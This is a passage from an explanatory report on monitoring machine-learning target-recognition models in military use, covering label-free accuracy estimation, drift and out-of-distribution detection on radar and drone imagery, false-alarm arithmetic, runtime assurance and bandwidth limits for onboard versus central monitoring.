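| 2 standard deviations | About 16 days | About 5 days |

A CUSUM is worse than the daily test at detecting brief shocks. Suppose the enemy uses decoys for only one day, which moves a measure by four standard deviations. This adds 3.5 to the sum, about half the alarm threshold, whereas the daily test would catch the change about two times in three. A unit that expects both slow drift and sudden deception therefore needs both kinds of alarm. The waiting times are also accurate only if days vary independently. A week of fog, for example, pushes every day's value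 in the same direction.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An alarm about the data does not show whether the model has become less accurate. Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly from the model's confidence scores. The most obvious method is to average the scores, so a mean confidence of 80% gives an estimate of 80% accuracy. This works only if the scores are still well calibrated in the field.

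Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not take the scores at face value. Engineers first run the model on labelled validation images from the original conditions and find its error rate. They then choose a threshold t so that the share of validation images scoring below t equals that error rate:

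share of validation images with s < t = validation error

In the field, they count the images that score below the same threshold:

estimated accuracy = 1 − share of field images with s < t

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of validation images, and 10% of all validation images score below 0.62, which becomes the threshold. If 25% of field images score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The validation images below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, since only the number of images below the threshold and the number of errors have to match. The score s can be the model's highest confidence in any class, or the negative entropy, Σ_k p_k ln(p_k), where p_k is the model's confidence in class k.

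Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simplified case with two features, one always reliable and the other only correlated with the right answer. For example, a model might recognise tanks partly by their shape and partly by the dirt roads on which most of them stood in the training pictures. When tanks leave the roads, the model's accuracy falls, but the old threshold still gives a correct estimate of it. The proof no longer applies if the reliable feature also changes. They also show that ATC can overestimate accuracy when the clearest examples disappear. Partial camouflage could plausibly cause this by making the shapes of tanks harder to recognise.

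### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Another method trains two models on the same data from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of field images on which they disagree. This doubles the computation needed for training.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, 80% of models trained this way predict "tank" and 20% predict "truck", and that 80% of such images show tanks and 20% show trucks. A randomly chosen model is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%. The disagreement rate equals the error rate here because the models' predictions are split in the same proportions as the true labels.

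Now suppose the enemy fits trucks with fake turrets, so that only 40% of these images show tanks. If the models label the images as before, they still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Both models wrongly treat a turret as a reliable sign of a tank, and a second copy trained on the same pictures does not correct this error.

### How accurate the estimates were

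Garg and colleagues tested these methods on public benchmarks. They kept each trained model fixed, ran it on images that differed from its training data, and compared each estimate with the true accuracy. The methods had no access to the field labels, which the researchers used only to calculate the true accuracy. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. All the scores were calibrated on the original data.

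| Benchmark and type of shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC with negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (FMoW), natural shift | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Photographs (ImageNet), newly collected or in other styles | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Photographs (ImageNet), artificial noise and blur | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), other digit collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
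| Non-living objects, subtypes seen in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The satellite result is the most encouraging for military use. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by less than three points on average, while estimates from uncalibrated average confidence were off by 33.5. Developers could easily add ATC to an existing model, since it needs only labelled validation images and the model's scores.

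The last row matters most because it resembles a tank detector meeting a new enemy variant that was not in its training set. The researchers trained models on some subtypes of each class and tested them on others. ATC was still better than the alternatives, but it was least reliable here, with estimates off by 18 points on average. An estimate of 75% could easily go with a true accuracy of 57% or 93%.

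The experiments also used classifiers, which give an answer and a score for every case. An object detector gives no score to a tank that it never proposed, so ATC could at best estimate the precision of its detections, not its recall. The image models date from before 2022, and the size of the errors may differ for current models.

### Fewer targets or better-hidden ones?

Label-shift estimation uses the model's outputs to work out how common the targets are. Suppose testers ran a detector on 1,000 validation frames, half of which contained a vehicle. It flagged 400 of the 500 frames with vehicles, a recall of 80%, and 50 of the 500 empty frames, a false-positive rate of 10%. If π is the share of field frames that contain a vehicle, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of frames flagged is

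q = π × r + (1 − π) × f

Rearranged, this gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the field, the detector flags 24% of frames. If recall and the false-positive rate have not changed, π is 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. Without any labels, the unit can then infer that vehicles have become rarer and calculate that precision has fallen from 89% to 67%.

The calculation works only if recall has not changed. Suppose vehicles are actually present in 40% of frames, and half of them are hidden so well by nets that the detector treats those frames as empty. It flags 80% of the frames with uncovered vehicles and 10% of the frames with covered ones, so its recall is 45%. It also flags 10% of the frames with no vehicle, so it again flags 24% of all frames. The confidence scores don't help either, because covered vehicles produce the same scores as empty ground.

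Many other combinations fit the same 24%. Recall would be 60% if 28% of frames contained vehicles, and 30% if 70% did. The table also includes another explanation, that the mix of images has changed but the meaning of a flag has not, so 89% of flagged frames and 18% of unflagged ones contain a vehicle, as in the validation data.

| Explanation for 240 flagged frames in 1,000 | Frames with vehicles | Missed | Precision | Recall |
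|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer vehicles, equally visible (label shift) | 200 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| Different mix of images, flags mean the same (covariate shift) | About 351 | About 138 | 89% | 61% |
| More vehicles, half of them hidden | 400 | 220 | 75% | 45% |

Operators who checked only the flagged frames would rate the detector higher when it missed 220 vehicles than when it missed 40. A commander who took the 24% to mean fewer vehicles would be right in the first case but badly wrong in the last.

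### The proof that accuracy cannot be identified without assumptions

Garg and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Suppose engineers know the exact joint distribution of images and labels in the training data and the exact distribution of images in the field. They can calculate any given classifier's field accuracy if and only if this knowledge, together with their assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, in the field.

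It is easy to see why one possibility is enough. The accuracy of a classifier f is the average, over field images, of the probability that its answer is the right label:

accuracy = E_x[P(y = f(x) | x)]

Engineers who know P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, can calculate a classifier's accuracy without the correct answers. But suppose two different versions of P(y | x), P₁ and P₂, both fit everything the engineers know. On each image where they differ, at least one label is more probable under P₁ than under P₂, because the probabilities of all labels add up to 1 in each version. A classifier that always gives such a label on those images is more accurate if P₁ is true than if P₂ is true, and the engineers cannot determine which is true from what they know.

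More unlabelled images would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of them. Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. The same unlabelled data can be consistent with both, and a method that gives the right error rate under one gives the wrong rate under the other.

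The estimates can still be useful despite this result. Label-shift estimation is sound if a unit has good reason to believe that only the number of vehicles has changed, perhaps because it has moved to a quiet sector where the same enemy uses the same equipment. But that reason has to come from outside the model's data, and an enemy who adapts will try to make such assumptions false.

### Rehearsing drift before fielding

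Engineers can choose better monitors if they study a model's weaknesses before releasing it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the Department of Defense, has worked on this approach. *Augur* (2022) notes that large organisations retrain their models periodically to avoid drift, while others lack the data and resources to do so. It proposes analysing how a model behaves under drift during development, to choose the metrics and thresholds for monitoring it later. SEI's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* blog presents a newer open-source toolset, Portend, which simulates drift and identifies suitable metrics for detecting it in operation.

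Suppose developers have 1,000 labelled images and add artificial fog at three strengths. The labels still apply to the fogged images, so the developers can measure recall at each strength. Recall is 80% on clear images, 78% in light fog, 65% in medium fog and 40% in heavy fog. A contrast index changes sharply in light fog and hardly changes after that, so it would raise an alarm about a harmless change. Average confidence falls from 0.80 on clear images to 0.79, 0.70 and 0.55 as the fog thickens. An alarm that goes off when average confidence falls below 0.75 would separate harmless fog from harmful fog, and the unit could use it without any labels from the field.

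Tuning on simulated changes depends on simulating the right ones, and developers can simulate fog and blur but not a kind of netting they have never seen. An experiment by Garg and colleagues suggests how large the resulting errors can be. They took a method that estimates the loss of accuracy from the drop in average confidence and tuned it on labelled images of animals and other living things, using only subtypes that the model had seen in training. On new subtypes, tuning reduced the method's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but this was still worse than the 10.2 that ATC achieved without any tuning.

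### Detecting only harmful changes

Much recent work tries to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to reduce the model's accuracy. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a method that uses decision trees to find the zones where a model is often wrong, and triggers improvement only when drift is harmful. For example, a tree might show that a detector is right on 55% of low-contrast images with small targets and on 92% of all others. If the difficult group grows from 10% to 40% of the images, expected accuracy falls from 88% to 77%. If brightness changes but the size of the group does not, no alarm is needed. This estimate relies on the covariate-shift assumption that accuracy within each group stays the same.

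The same paper summarises D3Bench, a comparison of three open-source monitoring tools. Evidently AI stood out for detecting drift in general, while NannyML was best at identifying when a shift happened and estimating its effect on accuracy. The choice of software therefore depends on which of these abilities a unit needs. *Towards Reliable AI in 6G* (2025) also proposes a batch test that works with any type of model, for wireless networks in which changes to the surroundings can make old radio measurements misleading.

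Another approach monitors which parts of the input a model relies on. In the 2026 study *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, Arganda-Carreras applied it to simulated port surveillance, with scenarios that included too many obstacles in the port and malicious attacks on vessels. The study concludes that the approach works well but needs more powerful hardware. That could be a serious limit on a drone or a small boat.

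None of these experiments used imagery from a fielded military system. The satellite benchmark and the drone images of the sea look most like such imagery, and the simulated port has the most similar threats. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* describes a method, developed for the needs of the US Army Research Laboratory, that combines a drift metric with human interaction to alert users and support retraining. But a method's military purpose is not evidence that it works in combat, and civilian results are a weak substitute when an enemy may choose the shift. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies as one of six areas where production monitoring needs to improve.

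### Using an alarm to direct scarce labels

Label-free methods are most useful for deciding when and where people should look. In the example with 240 flagged frames, vehicles would be present in about 5% of the 760 unflagged frames if targets had become rarer, 18% if the mix of images had changed, and 29% if half the vehicles were hidden. An audit of 200 unflagged frames would find about 11, 36 or 58 missed vehicles, and chance would rarely make the first case look like either of the others. At ten seconds a frame, the audit takes just over half an hour.

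Like blind review, the audit fails if the nets also hide the vehicles from the analysts. The unit should audit a small random sample every week, even without an alarm, because vehicles that look like empty ground may not trigger one. It should audit a larger sample after each alarm.

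## Can a platform recognise inputs its model was not trained for?

The tests in the previous section compare batches of images, so an alarm may come hours after a crew has acted on a wrong detection. Out-of-distribution detection checks one input at a time, and Leest and colleagues distinguish it from drift detection in the same way. At the moment of use, software scores how closely the input resembles the training data and flags it if the score is too low. A drone can run the check on board and respond before anyone relies on the model's answer.

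The evidence consists of radar tests on military vehicles, civilian benchmarks, mathematical proofs and Pentagon guidance. It suggests that detectors of unfamiliar inputs work well on inputs that look nothing like the training data and badly on near-copies of familiar objects, the inputs an enemy has the most reason to produce.

### Three scores

In each of the formulas below, a low score means that the input looks unfamiliar. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability:

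s(x) = max_k p_k

A platform can use the model's highest confidence in any class to help recognise unfamiliar inputs, which requires no extra computation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score remains highly competitive with more elaborate methods. Its weakness, as described earlier, is that a clear picture and an unfamiliar one can both get a confidence of 90%.

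The energy score uses the raw scores z_k directly. In its simplest form it is

s(x) = ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

and engineers call the negative of this number the energy. The clear picture, with raw scores of 8.0 and 5.8, gets an energy score of 8.1. The unfamiliar one, with 1.0 and −1.2, gets 1.1, so a threshold of 5 would flag only the unfamiliar one. This works as long as unfamiliar pictures produce low raw scores. If high contrast raised the raw score for "missile", the metal roof in the earlier example would look more familiar than many real missiles.

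The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's features, the list of numbers f(x) that the network computes just before its final layer:

s(x) = −min_k (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

μ_k is the average feature list of the training images in class k, and the matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. Suppose the average tank has features (5, 2), the features vary independently, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. An image at (7, 2) lies two standard deviations from the average, which gives a score of −4. An image at (5, 2.5) is nearer in ordinary distance but lies five standard deviations away, so it scores −25 and looks far stranger.

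### Setting the threshold and measuring the result

Developers rarely have examples of the inputs they want to catch, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data. With 2,000 validation images, they can put it just above the 100th-lowest score, so that 95% of the images pass. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs in the field, if those inputs resemble the validation data.

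The usual summary of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input x scores higher than a randomly chosen novel input x′, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′))

Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one novel image, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

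AUROC covers all thresholds, but a platform uses only one, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). If novel inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. Many papers instead treat familiar inputs as the positives, and then FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that pass unflagged when 95% of familiar ones do. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are novel, an FPR95 of 40% means 95 novel inputs caught and 3,960 false alarms under the first definition, but 60 caught and 495 false alarms under the second.

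Benchmarks also tend to choose the threshold after seeing the test data, which nobody can do in the field. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a study of recognising radio transmitters, reports one error rate at a threshold picked on the test signals and another at a threshold fixed beforehand on the original data. Only the second rate resembles what a fielded system would achieve.

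### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a drone processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. Its detector catches 95% of the novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. As with the tank detector in the quiet sector, this share falls as the inputs it is looking for become rarer, and AUROC does not reflect the drop.

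| Novel inputs among 10,000 | Familiar inputs wrongly flagged | Alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 2% |
| 100 | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,400 | 68% |
| 100 | 1% | 194 | 49% |
| 100 | 40% | 4,055 | 2% |

The detector catches 95% of the novel inputs in every row. With 100 novel inputs, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the familiar ones for half its alarms to be real.

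A second look helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. Requiring two flags would then cut the false alarms from 495 to about 25 and still catch 90 of the 100 novel inputs, so 78% of alarms would be real. Errors in successive video frames aren't independent, because an odd shadow that triggers a flag in one frame will still be there in the next. A different sensor or viewing angle comes closer to independence.

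Recent benchmarks show that it is optimistic to expect to catch 95% of novel inputs with 5% false flags. *Open Horizons* (2025) set thresholds to reject 95% of unknown images and tested several scores on different image networks. The table gives results for the three scores described above on ResNet-50, a long-established network, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| Score | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: familiar images flagged | CLIP: AUROC | CLIP: familiar images flagged |
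|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.60 | 87% | 0.84 | 40% |
| Energy | 0.65 | 85% | 0.87 | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 95% | 0.88 | 52% |

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance on ResNet-50 but had the highest AUROC of the three scores on CLIP. However, at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown images, it also wrongly flagged more familiar images on CLIP than either of the other scores, so a unit that chose its detector by AUROC alone would have picked the one with the most false alarms.

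### Tests on radar images of military vehicles

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested whether such flags predict a model's mistakes. They trained 50 copies of a network, each from a different random starting point, to recognise ten types of vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise, and examined four copies in detail. They scored each new image by its distance in feature space from the nearest training image, and set the threshold to flag about 1% of familiar images.

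| Test images | Flagged, range over four networks | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images from a higher angle (114 images, two vehicle types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct class exists |

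The detector flagged every photograph and noise image, but radar operators don't need help recognising those. It also flagged most of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks classified very well. On the high-angle images, the network with the most images flagged (96%) was also the most accurate (81%), while another had 88% flagged and got only 26% right. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection cannot replace measuring performance, because a model can handle many inputs that differ from its training data.

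The flags were still informative on the real images taken from similar angles, where all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on the others. However, the threshold, which was meant to flag 1% of familiar inputs, flagged 16–32% of real images showing the same ten vehicle types. A unit that set its threshold in the laboratory could therefore face many times more false alarms than it had planned for.

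Results also depend on which vehicles are unknown, so an enemy can change the detector's performance by choosing which vehicles to send. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, used real radar images of ten vehicle types, trained the network on some of them and treated the rest as unknown. In one test, the known types were a howitzer and four other armoured vehicles, and the unknown types were a bulldozer, two tanks, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun. One of the scores they tried reached an AUROC of 0.81. When Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown groups, that score's AUROC fell to 0.66. With three known types and seven unknown ones, it was 0.91.

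The amount of training data mattered even more. With all 1,784 training images, the same score had an AUROC of 0.92. With only 90 images (5%), it had 0.53, which is little better than guessing. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found a similar effect in radar images, where more examples of each known vehicle greatly improved detection of vehicle types withheld from training but made little difference for inputs less like the training data. Both studies predate 2025 and used small collections of images, so current systems may do better.

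### Near-copies and good decoys

Inputs close to the training data are the hardest to flag. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag dogs, and the AUROC was 0.537. The features of dogs and cats overlapped because the network had only needed to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and fur and four legs are enough for that.

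A decoy tank can escape detection in the same way. A network trained to distinguish tanks from trucks may rely on the turret and the gun barrel, and a good inflatable tank has both. If the decoy and the real tank produce the same features, no threshold on any of the three scores can separate them, because the final layer computes the raw scores from those features. The image may show something that would expose the decoy, perhaps a wrinkle in its skin, but the network has discarded that information.

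Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem a better score could fix. For four networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, an advantage that no fielded detector has. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets of novel images. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the features that helped with one set of novel images hurt with others. Training a model on known decoys should help it recognise them, but the enemy may build a different decoy, and Li and colleagues argue that such training doesn't solve the general problem.

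They also describe the opposite error. A model can be uncertain about a familiar image because the image is ambiguous, such as a distant vehicle half behind a wall. A detector based on confidence will flag it as novel, although the training data may contain hundreds of similar images.

Object detectors can also miss a novel object altogether, which leaves no score to check. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on everyday photographs of objects outside their training classes, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar detections pass. Near objects resembled a trained class, as a fox resembles a dog. The detectors identified about 14% of near objects as unknown, and mistook them for a known class more often than they did distant ones. They identified about 3% of the most distant objects as unknown with most kinds of score, and about 9% with scores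 based on features. They drew no box around most of the distant objects. In one part of an older benchmark, a detector trained on driving scenes found nothing in 59% of the images.

The model is likely to draw a box around a near-copy of a tank, such as a decoy or a new variant, and label it "tank" with a normal-looking score. It may draw no box around an unfamiliar kind of launcher, which leaves nothing to flag. The usual AUROC figures would show little of this because they cover only the boxes the model draws.

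### What theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that when familiar and novel inputs overlap, software cannot in general learn to detect the novel ones from familiar examples alone, however many it is given. If some decoys look exactly like tanks to the sensor, any rule that flags those decoys also flags the tanks.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when no input could be both familiar and novel. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the training images alone don't determine whether a new image that falls in a gap is familiar or novel.

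Detection becomes possible if novel inputs always lie at least a known distance from familiar ones. Suppose one number describes each image, the training images have the values 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0, and no novel input comes within 1.0 of a familiar one. The software can then accept everything from 1.0 to 3.7 and from 4.0 to 6.0. It will reject a familiar image at 3.8, but one more training image near that value would correct the mistake. With more training images, the errors on familiar images shrink towards zero, and the software still accepts no novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks often have properties like this.

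Fang and colleagues likewise show that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data, which fits the perfect scores on photographs in the radar tests. But camouflage and decoys are meant to reduce that difference, so a guarantee that requires a minimum difference does not cover an opponent who uses them. Fang and colleagues conclude that we "should not expect a universally working" detection algorithm.

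### What the platform does after a flag

A flag is useful only if the platform then does something safer than accepting the model's answer. The simplest response is to abstain, or give no answer. This needs no radio link and takes no time, but it throws away correct answers. In the radar tests by Rainey and colleagues, the best of the four networks classified 87% of 1,345 real images correctly. Discarding the 432 flagged images would have raised its accuracy on the rest to 92%. That would have removed 96 errors and 336 correct answers, leaving 76 errors.

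Whether a platform should abstain on unfamiliar inputs depends on the mission. A reconnaissance drone that skips a third of its images loses information, but its operator can send it back for another pass. If an air-defence system does not classify an approaching missile, the missile may destroy the ship. Enemy crews could also exploit abstention easily by painting strange patterns on their vehicles so that drones do not engage them.

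The platform can instead refer inputs to a person. The 590 alarms in the earlier example, of which 95 were for novel inputs, would take an operator 98 minutes to review at ten seconds each. The operator may recognise a vehicle that the model has never seen, but will not be shown a decoy that passes the check. There may also be too little time to consult an operator. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first detects its target from 3 kilometres away has ten seconds left, hardly enough to send a picture and receive a considered answer.

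If jamming cuts the link, the platform must follow a default chosen before launch. If the default is to continue, the enemy can disable the safeguard by jamming, and if it is to stop, jamming combined with an odd-looking vehicle can halt the mission. US policy limits this choice for autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, a review panel must verify before formal development begins that the weapon will complete its engagement in the time the commander intends, obtain further orders or terminate the engagement. The rule does not require a detector of novel inputs, but a weapon that has one still needs an approved action for when nobody responds.

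The guidebook also describes runtime assurance, in which a less capable but more dependable function runs alongside the machine-learning model. A decision module chooses between them in real time. It may check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or the model's output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change to the input would alter the answer. Out-of-distribution detection can perform the input check.

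Suppose the model handles 98% of familiar inputs correctly but only 40% of novel ones, while the simpler function handles 85% of both. If one input in 100 is novel, switching to the simpler function whenever the detector from the earlier example flags an input gains about 43 correct results per 10,000 inputs among the novel ones and loses about 64 among familiar ones flagged by mistake. Success on novel inputs rises from 40% to 83%, but overall success falls from 97.4% to 97.2%. If one input in ten were novel, overall success would rise from 92.2% to 95.9%. When novel inputs are rare, runtime assurance therefore slightly lowers overall success in exchange for fewer mistakes on novel inputs. This is worthwhile if such a mistake could kill civilians, but perhaps not if it would only waste a photograph.

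A platform that detects an unfamiliar input also needs a dependable alternative to its model. An autopilot can follow a planned route using conventional control rules, but no simple rule reliably recognises a camouflaged tank, which is why the armed forces turned to machine learning. For target recognition, the alternative will often be a simpler action, such as holding fire or continuing to track the object without classifying it.

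The Department warns that combining the parts creates new ways to fail. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that switching in both directions is quick and dependable, and that the alternative works in the cases where the system uses it. They also have to check that the combination fits the platform's power and cooling limits. If the alternative is a person, the tests must also cover that person's fatigue, attention and reaction time. If an input's score hovers around the threshold, the system could switch back and forth several times a second. Engineers can prevent this by setting a higher threshold for returning to the model than for leaving it, although the system will then spend longer on the weaker alternative.

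### Will operators ignore the alarms?

When 16% of alarms are real, an operator who dismisses every alarm without looking is right 84% of the time. A busy crew could learn that habit within days. If the crew checks only half of the alarms, it catches about 48% of novel inputs, even with a detector that flags 95% of them.

Leest and colleagues report that excessive alerts cause fatigue among engineers who monitor civilian systems. The Department of Defense gives a hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded for never missing an attack. Training for that goal raises the false-alarm rate, possibly until the device is unusable on real missions. Neither source measures how often soldiers ignore alarms, but given the arithmetic, they have good reason to.

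Raising the alarm only when the model's output affects a decision would help. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 inputs lead to a proposed strike and that 2 of these are novel. The detector would raise about 12 alarms, of which about 2 would be real. The share of real alarms would still be 16%, but a crew can spend a minute on each of 12 alarms. The other flags need no immediate response. The unit can count them as a possible sign of drift, and the platform can store the images for later study.

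## Should monitoring happen on the platform or at a central site?

A drone can store images that its model flagged as unfamiliar, but they don't help developers until someone can view and label them. Monitoring software can run on the platform, run at a central site that receives the raw data, or be split between the two. Most evidence on how these designs work comes from officials and suppliers describing US Navy programmes, and none of it compares the designs under equal conditions. The bandwidth figures below are for a hypothetical drone.

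### Three designs

In the first design, the drone does all its own monitoring. It compares recent images and confidence scores with reference statistics on board, and sends at most an alarm. This works with the radio off, but the drone can use only its own data. The unit in the earlier example needed 62 labels to notice a fall in precision from 85% to 70%, which took 12 weeks at five labels a week. Ten aircraft that pooled their labels would need about nine days. A single drone's data also don't show whether its pictures have darkened because of the weather or a dirty lens, but a comparison with other drones in the same area usually would.

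The second design sends every recording to a central site, where a team labels images, compares aircraft and retrains the model. Engineers there can also run each new version on last year's flights, which they could not do with summaries alone. But May Casterline, a data scientist at Nvidia who co-chaired the National Academies' study, told Federal News Network that the commercial practice of sending everything to a cloud does not work under military conditions, because uploading is difficult in many places where the armed forces operate. She also pointed to extreme limits on size, weight and power. These limits constrain monitoring on the platform too, because it competes with the recognition model for the same processor.

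In the third design, the platform computes statistics and sends them with a small selection of images.

| | All on the platform | Raw data to a central site | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Recordings on board until overwritten | Everything, in a central archive | Recordings on board; statistics and samples at the centre |
| Sent | Alarms at most | All recordings | Statistics, samples and, on request, particular recordings |
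| Labelled | What the crew corrects | Anything the central team chooses | The samples, plus the crew's corrections |
| Returned | Nothing until a technician installs an update | Retrained models | Retrained models, new thresholds and new rules for choosing samples |
| Main weakness | Few labels and no comparison with other platforms | Delay | Failures that the selection leaves out |

### What fits through the link

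Twenty hours of video at 5 megabits a second comes to 360,000 megabits, or 45 gigabytes. Over a link of 256 kilobits (0.256 megabits) a second, sending it takes

360,000 / 0.256 ≈ 1.4 million seconds ≈ 16 days

Each hour of video takes almost 20 hours to transmit, so a drone that flies every day has a growing backlog of video to send. If the drone instead sends one kilobyte of statistics for each minute of flight, the whole flight produces 1.2 megabytes, which takes under 40 seconds to send.

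| Sent from a 20-hour flight | Size | Time at 256 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| All video | 45 GB | 16 days |
| 100 ten-second clips | 625 MB | 5.4 hours |
| 100 still images of 3 MB each | 300 MB | 2.6 hours |
| A list of 256 features for one frame every second | 37 MB | 19 minutes |
| One kilobyte of statistics a minute | 1.2 MB | 38 seconds |

A kilobyte can hold the model's version number, the threshold, the number of detections in each class, and coarse histograms of contrast and confidence. That is enough to calculate a population stability index for each measure. Maximum mean discrepancy compares individual images, so it needs the feature lists. Neither the histograms nor the feature lists let a person check whether a detection was right, because that requires the image. A retrained model also produces different features, so the old feature lists can't serve as a reference for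 the new version.

The central site has to send the corrected model back over the same link. A model with 100 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, is 400 megabytes and takes three and a half hours to send. Storing each parameter in one byte cuts that to 52 minutes, and developers often do this anyway so that the model fits the platform's processor. The central site should then test the one-byte version, since the crew will use that one.

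Storage is a much smaller problem than transmission. A one-terabyte drive holds video from 22 such flights, so the drone can keep three weeks of daily video even if it sends almost none. When troops report a vehicle that the software missed, the central site can request ten minutes of relevant video, which takes about three and a quarter hours to send.

### Choosing the samples

The 20-hour flight contains 7,200 ten-second clips. Even if the link ran at full speed throughout, it could carry only about 370 of them, or 5%. Each rule for choosing which clips to send misses some kinds of problems.

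| The platform sends clips in which... | Useful for finding | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| the confidence score is near the threshold | Difficult cases | Confident errors; vehicles that score like empty ground |
| the out-of-distribution detector raised a flag | New terrain, camera faults, strange objects | Good decoys and near-copies of known vehicles |
| an operator rejected a detection | False alarms | Vehicles that the software and the operator both overlooked |
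| two sensors disagree | Errors by one sensor | Errors that both sensors share |
| a random draw picked them | Any kind of error, in proportion | Most rare events, unless the sample is large |

Suppose the model missed a vehicle in 144 of the 7,200 clips. In 24 of them, the vehicle's score was just below the threshold, and in the other 120 it was as low as the score for bare ground. If the drone sends only the 300 clips with scores near the threshold, the labellers will find the 24 misses but none of the 120. The developers will get useful training examples but a badly misleading estimate of the model's recall.

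The link has room for about 68 more clips per flight. If these were drawn at random from the remaining 6,900, labellers would find only one or two misses per flight, but about 12 after ten flights. Each random clip stands for about 101 that stayed on board, so they would estimate 1,200 misses among the remaining clips over ten flights, with a range of roughly 600 to 1,900 due to chance. This estimate is imprecise but good enough to show that most of the misses lie outside the group near the threshold.

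The random clips need a reserved share of the link. If the drone sends its most suspicious clips first and the connection fails halfway, the random ones never leave the aircraft. This would happen most often on flights with many suspicious clips, so the record would have the fewest random clips from days when the model was performing poorly. The software also has to avoid sending duplicates, because one parked truck with a score near the threshold can fill dozens of clips.

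### Recordings that nobody kept

The mixture depends on the platform storing the data it does not send. Wiping the drives after each mission, as the P-8 submarine hunters mentioned earlier did, loses that data. *Point, click, destroy* adds that the Maven team obtained P-8 data after some resistance from the Navy, and supplemented it with hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as port cameras, infrared systems and buoys.

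The review gives no reason for wiping the drives. It may have made sense for an aircraft crew, since an empty drive has space for the next mission and holds no secrets if the aircraft is lost. Other sources can supply training examples, but they can't show how the software performed on a particular flight. If the Navy learned in March that a submarine had passed under a patrol in January, only the January recording could show whether the software had missed it.

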